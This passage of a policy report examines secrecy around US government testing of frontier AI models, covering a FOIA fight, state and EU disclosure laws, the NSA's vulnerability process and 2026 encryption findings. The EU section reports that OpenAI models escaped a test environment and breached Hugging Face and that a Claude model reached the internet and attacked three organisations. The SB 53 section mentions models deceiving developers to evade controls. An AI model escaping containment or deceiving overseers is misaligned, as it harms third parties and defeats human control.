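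According to The Information, the October 30 refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. The refusal did not necessarily break the agreement, because an agreement about which records an agency will process, and by when, does not usually require it to give up its exemptions.

### The 30 withheld records

ONCD sent the October 30 letter and a Vaughn index on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives the most detailed account of the two documents. It summarises the copy Protect Democracy posted.

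| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

An agency needs only one valid exemption to withhold a piece of information. To get the framework, Protect Democracy has to defeat three.

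Exemption 5 looks like the weakest of the exemptions for withholding the framework. The administration had announced that the framework was complete, and a completed set of rules is hard to describe as part of a discussion that comes before a decision. The government's position would be better if the July 31 document was really a draft, as Forlini's sources suggested, but that would mean the administration announced that the framework was complete before it was quite finished.

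The government also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the State Department to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, because the White House had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about a document that officials have shown to AI companies.

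Exemption 3 is also an odd fit. The 2015 act protects details of threats and defences that companies share with the government, whereas the framework consists of rules the government wrote for companies. The framework might quote or summarise something a company submitted, but that would justify removing only that passage, not all seven pages. The act's expiry date probably doesn't matter, because its protection continues for information that companies shared while it was in force.

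That leaves Exemption 1. ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This wording is closest to "exceptionally grave damage", the standard for Top Secret, but it doesn't match the standard for any of the three classification levels.

The government also says it cannot reasonably separate out a single passage for release. This is hard to believe of the framework, because President Trump's executive order already discloses part of what it is supposed to contain, including the 30-day limit on government access and the selection of trusted partners, and any sentence that only repeats the order is already public.

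**The draft order** will probably be the easiest record for the government to withhold. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final order, and the index says it includes a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. Agencies commonly use Exemption 5 to withhold both drafts and legal advice.

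More surprisingly, the government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The four agencies apparently found no finished memorandum on that authority. One may exist elsewhere, perhaps at the Justice Department, which is not a defendant. But the index does not help the administration rebut the claim that it set up the review without working out its legal basis.

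The remaining records are emails to AI labs, and one letter from the Commerce Department, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The letter may be Commerce Secretary Lutnick's of June 26, which listed the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5. The messages continue until September 17, long after the government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. The index is therefore some evidence that officials were still approving partners under the new system and treating at least one model as covered.

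The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that labs had submitted to ONCD. This matches OpenAI's account of proposing customers for GPT-5.6. It gives Exemption 4 a solid basis, because a lab doesn't want its rivals to know who its best customers are. There may also be a security reason for withholding the names, since a foreign intelligence service would like to know which hospitals or banks have a model worth stealing.

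But Exemption 4 protects what a company supplied, such as a customer list, rather than the government's decision about who on the list may have a model. A court might therefore require the agencies to release any criteria, conditions or explanations that officials added, with the names removed. The exemption is also weaker for a partner that has already announced its access, because neither the partner nor the lab is keeping the relationship private. Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't indicate whether the messages contain criteria or only names.

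The index has no entry for the terms of joining GOLD EAGLE. The agencies may have no such document, may have searched too narrowly, or may have read the request differently from Protect Democracy. The group can ask the court to review whether the search was adequate, which is a separate question from whether the exemptions apply.

### From "unclassified" to Exemption 1

In August, a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Twelve weeks later, ONCD gave classification as one of its reasons for withholding the same framework.

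The two statements may contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The unnamed official was speaking about unclassified "things" in general. Protect Democracy treats the remark as an admission that the framework was not classified, which is the natural reading in context but not the only one. However, Trump's order also suggests that the framework was not classified, because it provides for a classified benchmark but does not describe the framework as classified.

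Perhaps the framework contained some classified details, such as a reference to the threshold, and the official spoke imprecisely. In that case Exemption 1 protects those details, but the government still has to explain why it can't release the rest.

Someone may instead have classified the framework after Protect Democracy requested it. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, allows an agency to classify information after receiving a FOIA request if it has not already officially released the information to the public. The agency must decide document by document, and its head, deputy head or senior official in charge of classification must take part personally or direct the work. These conditions are meant to stop junior employees from classifying information just to avoid an awkward request.

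An agency can also classify a record that it originally marked "unclassified". *Exemption 1*, a chapter in an older Justice Department guide to FOIA, cites a 1987 appeals court ruling that an agency had properly classified such a record after receiving a request for it. An unnamed official's remark to a reporter is weaker evidence than a written label, so the remark alone is unlikely to win Protect Democracy's case.

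The government may not classify information that does not need protection just to prevent or delay its release, so it matters when the framework was classified. If the framework carried a classification marking on July 31, the official's answer was misleading. If the marking dates from after August 7, the government should be able to name the senior official who approved it and explain what damage that person expected. The published accounts of the October letter do not include a classification date or the name of an approving official.

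A judge can privately inspect withheld documents. In *Canning et al v. United States Department of State* (D.D.C., 2015), another case in the Washington district court, the requesters twice asked the judge to inspect the classification markings this way. Protect Democracy could make the same request, and reviewing a seven-page document would add little to the court's work.

If the framework was already classified on August 4, all the company staff who read it that day should have had security clearances. If it wasn't, the government let company staff read something that it now considers gravely dangerous to disclose. Showing a document to selected companies is probably not the same as releasing it to the public, so the government has not lost its right to classify it. But a judge could reasonably ask what changed after August 4 to justify classifying it.

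Leaks are of limited help in getting the rules released. People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that the framework applied only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. But courts generally let an agency withhold information that has leaked, because a reader can't be sure a leak is accurate until the government confirms it.

### How far do judges defer?

As written, FOIA does not require judges to defer to the government. The court must review the agency's decision to withhold records afresh, and the agency bears the burden of proof. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not question the government's decision to classify a record. The next year Congress amended the law, over President Ford's veto, to let judges examine classified records in private and decide whether the classification was proper.

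Judges seldom overrule security officials. They give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement about the harm disclosure would cause, and usually accept it if the prediction is detailed and plausible. Judges reason that they see one document at a time, while an intelligence officer may know how a foreign government could combine it with others. The Department of Justice also often cites the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, in which the Court stressed the president's responsibility for protecting national security information, although that case concerned a worker's security clearance and not a FOIA request.

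But judges don't have to defer to a vague statement that merely repeats the words of the exemption, and they can give an agency's statement less weight if other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. Protect Democracy has the official's remark, the text of Trump's order and the meetings with companies. These don't prove that the framework is harmless, but together they give a judge a better reason to read the document than most FOIA plaintiffs can offer against a national security claim.

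The group's chances probably vary widely by record. It could plausibly win at least part of the framework, since a procedure for submitting models is not obviously a secret and officials must justify every passage they withhold. The partners' names and the legal advice in the draft order will be harder to get. If a judge accepts that the whole framework is properly classified, the group will lose on that record even if its objections to Exemptions 3 and 5 are right.

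Slow litigation also favours the government. The *Canning* requesters sued in 2013 and were still in court in 2015. If Protect Democracy's case takes as long, the agencies may have rewritten the framework before anyone else reads it.

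## Do AI laws make companies disclose what government tests find?

AI laws mostly don't require companies to disclose what government tests find. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. None of the three laws specifically requires a company to publish a government's test results, and all of them allow redactions for national security. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can demand documents and test models themselves but must keep much of what they learn confidential.

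These laws could still cover information that FOIA can't, because they apply to the companies, which know at least some of what the testers found.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to help.

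When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the company made under its framework, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

The law does not define "third-party evaluators", so the term could well include CAISI or the NSA. But a company could probably meet this requirement by writing that a government body had tested the model for two weeks, without naming the agency or giving a score.

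The company has to summarise results only for assessments under its own framework. If the framework makes CAISI's test a step in deciding whether to release a model, the company should summarise what CAISI found. If the test took place separately at the government's request, the company can argue that it owes the public no summary. Companies write their own frameworks, so they have a lot of control over which government test results they must summarise.

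The definition of catastrophic risk excludes much of what the government tests for. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For hacking, the model must also carry out the cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that takes over a simulated company network on its own might therefore show a catastrophic risk, if a similar attack on a real target could do enough damage. Helping a human criminal hack generally wouldn't count, even if the model made the criminal ten times as effective, though governments worry about that too. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, such as lawful hacking by the NSA.

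A company must publish its transparency report by the time it makes the model available for others to use. Giving the model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so the company can give it to CAISI without publishing a report. An early release to trusted partners probably does count, because hospitals and banks would be using the model to find flaws in their own systems. If CAISI discovers a danger after the release, the company doesn't have to publish a new report until it substantially modifies the model.

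### Redactions and reports to the state

A company can redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A classified test result would easily qualify, since publishing it could be a crime. The company must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It might write that it had removed a paragraph about cyber capabilities for national security reasons, or it could write less if even that would reveal something secret.

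The company decides what to redact without asking a state official first. It must keep the unredacted information for five years, which could help California's attorney general investigate a suspicious redaction. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This could matter for CAISI's agreements, whose confidentiality terms are unpublished. If a binding contract barred a company from revealing that CAISI had tested its model, the company might not have to mention the test. A memorandum of understanding that creates no binding duties would be weaker grounds for omitting it.

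The California Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

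An alarming test result is not a critical safety incident. The term covers certain actual harms, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report that combines and anonymizes information about incidents, but it must leave out anything that would compromise national security. Californians would therefore learn little from the state's files about what the government had found in a particular model.

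SB 53 does bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a developer learns from a secret test that its model could attack a power grid unaided, it may have to keep the test secret, but it can't assure customers that nobody has found such a risk. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect a company if the employees who wrote its public report lacked security clearances and didn't know the result.

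### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its rules on transparency reports, outside evaluators and redactions are nearly identical to California's.

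New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to an office within its Department of Financial Services. These reports are also exempt from public records requests. But the law has no exception for federal contracts, so a company that had promised CAISI confidentiality would need to rely on one of the ordinary grounds for redaction.

The New York office can also consider additional reporting and publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could ask developers which government bodies had tested their models and whether they had redacted the results. Such a rule could close part of the disclosure gap without a new statute, although companies could still withhold classified details.

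Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in 2027, but its requirements for a safety framework and annual audits start in 2028.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. It can therefore compare the company's public summary with the original and check whether the redactions were necessary. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. But the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can prohibit notes or copies.

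Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company can keep its redactions even if they ask for access to the report, so the private auditor may see more than the state does.

The auditor checks whether the company followed the law, not whether the model is safe. Illinois can't grant federal security clearances, so an auditor without one has no right to read a classified test result. The audit is the best check that any of the three laws provides on unclassified government results that a company keeps confidential.

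The federal government could oppose all three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that California's and New York's laws might conflict with the Trump administration's efforts to limit state regulation of AI. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If Anthropic built a system for the NSA alone, the Act would not cover it. But the Act would still cover the models that Anthropic sells to European businesses, even if the NSA had also tested or used them. American companies that sell AI in the EU have to comply with the Act (Euronews, 2026).

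Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For the most advanced models, this includes evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of internal or external red-teaming. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists "cyber offence" among the risks they must address. Unlike the American state laws, the Act doesn't limit this risk to attacks that a model carries out without human supervision.

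European officials could therefore ask a company for a confidential CAISI result that it holds. But an employee who gave them a classified result without American permission could be prosecuted in the United States. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models asks companies to send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself when a company's documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a large-scale risk. It has been able to enforce this power since August 2, 2026. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

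Before August, the Commission had to rely more on persuasion. According to the same article, it had asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The new power partly gets around American secrecy, because European testers who examine the same model may find the same hacking ability without seeing any classified document.

The public might still not learn what the tests find. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Europeans can request documents from the Commission under a separate EU law, which has exceptions for public security, commercial interests and investigations. The AI Act gives a second government a chance to check a model, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside that government can read the results.

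### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big test of these powers concerns hacking by AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies, but she described requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A request about external evaluation could lead a company to describe its work with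 CAISI, although the Commission hasn't published the questions.

As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected it to open one in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission found violations, it could fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

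The companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) pointed out that the exemption excludes real-world testing, but that it's unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Commission could argue that a company whose model later goes on the market was also required to assess the risks from its development, because Article 55 mentions risks that stem from "development". If it loses this argument, the Act will be much less useful for learning about dangers that appear before a model's release, which is when the US government does its most secret testing.

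### What must a company tell investors?

American securities law aims to protect investors, but it can also inform the public, because anyone can read a prospectus. A company that offers shares to the public must describe the material risks to its business, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It must also explain the material effects of government regulation.

A government's power to delay a flagship model would normally meet this standard, because a delay could reduce the company's sales and give competitors time to catch up. Anthropic would also need to be careful about describing such a delay as only a possibility, since the export-control order took two of its models off the market in June. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over risk warnings that did not disclose that a risk had already happened.

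But the company doesn't have to publish every test result. A result that could keep its main product off the market for a year is almost certainly material, while a poor score that delays a minor product by a week may not be. If securities rules require the company to disclose a material result that is unclassified, a promise to keep it confidential does not by itself excuse the company from doing so.

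The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, prohibits companies from including classified information, such as classified test results, in a prospectus. Under its Rule 171, a company that leaves out such information must file a statement from the relevant agency that the information is classified or that its status is still undecided. The SEC would then know that something was missing, and the company could still warn investors in general terms that the government might delay its models.

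Once its shares are on the market, a company can withhold more information. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over silence alone, only when an omission makes one of the company's statements misleading.

### A classified test finds a severe cyber risk

Suppose that in 2028 the NSA tests an unreleased model and finds that it can shut down a regional power grid without human help. The result is classified, and the NSA briefs two company employees who have clearances. The company plans to sell the model in all three states and the EU, and is about to offer shares to the public. If the laws haven't changed by then, they would apply roughly as follows.

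| Law | Who must be told? |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The company, but only "as appropriate" |
| California's SB 53 | The public must learn how far outside evaluators were involved. The company can redact the finding. |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The public, as in California. An auditor can check the company's unredacted reports but needs a clearance to see classified material. |
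| EU AI Act | The AI Office can ask for the company's own assessment of the risk. The company can't lawfully hand over the NSA's finding without US permission. |
| US securities law | Investors must learn about a material threat to the business, but not the classified finding. The SEC must get a statement about the omission. |

No law in the table guarantees that the public, a state official or a European regulator will learn what the NSA found. The company also wouldn't have to report the findings as a critical safety incident, because the model has not harmed anyone.

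The outcome could change if the company's own engineers found the same ability in an unclassified test. The government generally couldn't classify their result. If the test was part of the company's framework, the three states would require the company to publish a summary. The company could still redact details that would help an attacker, but it would have a harder time justifying the removal of the fact that the model was dangerous. However, the two employees with clearances couldn't tell their colleagues what to look for, so the engineers might never run the right test.

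## What follows when the tester is also a hacking agency?

While testing a model, the NSA may learn of a software flaw that it would rather exploit than see repaired. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but the NSA runs its secretariat, and a flaw that a company's model finds during a test might not go through it. There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept a flaw found in a test secret for its own use. In the closest known case, AI companies privately told the government in 2026 about weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the public reportedly heard about them months later.

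### The NSA's conflicting roles

In a December press release, the NSA (2026) described its work as "foreign signals intelligence (SIGINT) insights and cybersecurity products and services". It breaks into foreign communications and helps protect American ones. These jobs conflict when the agency finds a zero-day in a product that both Americans and its foreign targets use. If an American hospital and a foreign ministry have the same router, telling the manufacturer about a flaw protects the hospital but closes a way into the ministry.

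The NSA now also uses frontier models, and its director decides which ones count as covered frontier models. A model that finds zero-days is most valuable to a hacking agency while few others have it, because defenders with the same model could find and repair the same flaws. If the NSA advised a company to delay such a model, it might be protecting the public, prolonging its own advantage, or both, and an outsider couldn't tell which. The agency might also be lenient with a developer whose model it wanted to keep using.

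The best argument for giving the NSA the job anyway is its expertise. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. That probably underrates CAISI, whose testers found a serious attack on ChatGPT Agent. But CAISI, a civilian office with a budget of $10 million, can't replace an agency whose staff routinely hack well-defended networks.

### Government use of Anthropic's models

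The NSA was already using one of the most capable models in June 2026, when the government cut off some of the agency's access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the loss on June 23. According to a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which the Iran Herald reposted as *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, the New York Times reported that the agency had been using the model to find software weaknesses. The summary linked the loss to the export restrictions of June 12.

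Finding software weaknesses can be defensive or offensive work, so this report doesn't show that the NSA used Mythos 5 to attack anyone. The White House also took away the NSA's access, which is evidence against the simplest worry about the agency's motives, that its wish to keep a useful tool determined government policy.

CISA, which defends civilian agencies, had the opposite problem. Around June 10, it received full access to Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. A week later, the White House had still not set clear rules for using it, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

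The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk makes it harder to show that the NSA is neutral, because the NSA is part of that department and its director answers to Defense Secretary Hegseth. If the director decided that an Anthropic model had passed the threshold but a similar OpenAI model had not, Anthropic could not check whether he had applied the same standard to both, because the threshold and the test tasks are classified.

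No public evidence suggests this has happened, and the White House also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The dispute has not stopped officials from using Anthropic's models. In July a senior White House official said Mythos would help the government's new clearinghouse find vulnerabilities, an effort the Pentagon supports.

### How the government decides whether to disclose a zero-day

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for spying, police work or military operations. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have at stake. Officials had long treated the process as classified, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). On November 15, 2017, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published its charter.

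According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equity Policy and Processes*, he did so after allegations that major cyberattacks had exploited vulnerabilities the government had withheld. Six months earlier, the WannaCry attack had disrupted British hospitals using an exploit leaked from the NSA.

Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, the process starts when an agency learns of a vulnerability that is "newly discovered and not publicly known". The agency sends a description to the secretariat, which is part of the NSA, and the secretariat alerts the other agencies. If they disagree about what to do, the Equities Review Board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't.

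The CIA, the FBI and seven cabinet departments, including Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security, have seats on the board, according to Threatpost. If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the government tells the manufacturer within seven business days "when possible" (EPIC, *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws*, 2017). If the board votes to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

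The charter groups the board's criteria under four headings:

- **Defence.** Members consider how many people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether the manufacturer could repair it and users would install the patch.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and operations.** They consider how useful the flaw would be and whether the government has another way to get the same information.
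- **Commerce.** They consider how companies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.
- **International partnerships.** They consider how disclosure or secrecy would affect relations with other governments.

The charter gives no formula for weighing these against each other. Its stated priority is the public's interest in cybersecurity, and President Obama had made disclosure the default in January 2014. The government did not always follow that default. Healey, in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, concluded that the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" flaws it had kept in products from the network equipment makers Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet.

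Others think the government discloses too much. Fortune (2016) summarised an argument that American hackers already face more scrutiny and limits than their foreign competitors. On this view, intelligence agencies would need a stock of vulnerabilities to learn anything as more of the world's communications became encrypted.

Under the charter, nondisclosure agreements, memoranda of understanding and other agreements with private companies or foreign governments can also limit the government's freedom to disclose a flaw. An agency can therefore buy a hacking tool on terms that prevent it from telling the manufacturer of the flawed product how the tool works. In 2016, for example, the FBI opened a terrorist's iPhone with a purchased tool and said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

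The secretariat must produce an annual report, and the charter allows the government to give it to Congress. Since 2019 a statute has required the Director of National Intelligence to report yearly to the congressional intelligence committees, with some totals in an unclassified appendix. The director's office reported that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in 2023. It did not publish the number kept secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate how often it follows the default of disclosure.

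Congress has required reports on the process but has not written the process itself into law. Senators introduced a bill to do so in May 2017. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), warned that any administration could change the charter "with the stroke of a pen".

### If a model finds a flaw during a government test

The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw. It would therefore apply if the NSA gave an unreleased model the code of a widely used router and the model found a zero-day, even though a company's software made the discovery. Small differences in the circumstances would change this result.

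| Circumstances | Does the flaw enter the process? |
|---|---|
| NSA staff see the flaw, and the router's maker doesn't know about it | Yes |
| The testers planted the flaw in a practice program | No, because no real product has it |
| The AI company runs the test itself and gives the NSA only a score | No, because the government never learns what the flaw is |
| The AI company has already told the router's maker | No, because the charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it |
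| The NSA learned of the flaw under a nondisclosure agreement | Possibly, but the agreement may prevent disclosure |
| The flaw is in the AI company's own product, and the company saw it during the test | No, because the maker already knows |

Nondisclosure agreements are the most worrying case because they are a normal part of testing. They mainly protect the developer's secrets, but a carelessly written one could also require secrecy about a flaw in another company's router, even though that company has no say in the agreement.

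An AI company can largely prevent this by keeping its own record of what the model finds and telling the router's maker directly. The government generally can't classify a company's independent discovery. But if the test took place on a classified computer, the company's staff may never see the flaw, and the NSA and the review board would then decide whether to tell the maker.

The process also deals poorly with large numbers of flaws. A dozen agencies can debate what to do with one zero-day, but a good model may find hundreds in a week. The administration set up a separate organisation to handle discoveries on that scale.

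### GOLD EAGLE

On July 14, 2026, the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Trump had ordered the Treasury to form it in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

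The clearinghouse receives reports of flaws through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build. Its staff check that each flaw is real and try to keep organisations from duplicating work on it. Engineers from industry and government then rank the flaws and work on repairs. At the launch, officials said that the clearinghouse was already accepting reports but that they were still building a system to distribute them without leaks. Its list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any hostile intelligence service.

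CISA already ran a disclosure programme, and NIST kept a national vulnerability database. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* pointed out that the White House did not explain how it would protect the information or which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day. The announcement did not suggest that the government could force a company to fix a flaw.

Officials said open-source software providers were taking part, but the White House did not name any participating company. According to Protect Democracy, it also did not publish the terms of joining or the legal authority for the programme.

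GOLD EAGLE relies on companies to volunteer information that might embarrass them or get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability for sharing it, but only as long as Congress keeps renewing the law. The protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended them twice, the second time until September 30, 2026. In August the Senate passed a funding bill that would extend them to December 11, but the House's version did not include an extension.

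A senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the 2015 law were not renewed. As Protect Democracy noted, the law shields those who share information but does not itself authorise the government to run a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse therefore wouldn't have to close if the law lapsed, but a cautious company lawyer might advise against using it.

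The NSA publicly supports fixing flaws. On July 15 it joined CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing guidance on vulnerability disclosure, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. But the White House has not published a rule on whether NSA staff can see the Gold Eagle clearinghouse's reports, or whether they may exploit a flaw before users install the patch.

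The equities process would not settle this, because a flaw that a manufacturer reports in its own product counts as publicly known, so the review board has nothing to decide. Yet attackers can use the flaw for weeks or months, until most customers have updated. A published ban on using the clearinghouse's reports for espionage would deal with the problem and give companies a reason to trust the clearinghouse.

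### The encryption findings of 2026

Most internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. The two main methods are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. A powerful quantum computer could break both, so NIST has published post-quantum standards that use different mathematics. In June 2026 Trump set deadlines for agencies to switch to these standards. The most important systems must change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and agencies must finish the switch by 2035.

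VandeHei reported that private conversations about a more immediate danger began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies agreed. He gave no source for this account, and no official or company has publicly confirmed the request to pause.

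The companies have confirmed other parts of it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They defended continued research by saying that adversaries could make the same discoveries, an argument that would also apply to a request to pause.

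The first public sign of trouble came on November 30, when Anthropic published separate research describing theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic had already shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government. Experts could read the published papers, and they concluded that the attacks did not threaten encryption in use.

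Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. In a joint statement with ONCD and CISA, it said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice.

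The NSA told operators in technical guidance to remove several cryptographic methods not approved for national security systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. The agency did not describe these methods as broken. For systems that could not change yet, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

Experts tried to work out the rest from these hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that someone might have found a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of those curves, P-256, was "broken", though he cautioned that cryptographers use the word more broadly than others do. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects these accounts.

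Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Joyce, who had published the equities charter in 2017 before leaving government, thought people were reading too much into the warning.

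By the end of the week, Bitcoin had fallen sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quoted an official who said that "people don't need to hoard food". The joint statement of December 5, meant to calm the public, said that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. But neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or disclosed whether the discoveries weakened them or broke them completely, as Johnson (2026) pointed out the next day in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

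### What did the delay protect?

The delay most clearly protected the methods. A mathematical weakness in an encryption method can't be patched, so everyone who relies on the method has to replace it. That can take years, and anyone who learns the attack in the meantime may be able to use it. Even a hint about which method is weak would help a rival focus its research. The government also needed time to check the discoveries, since a false alarm about the world's encryption would do great damage.

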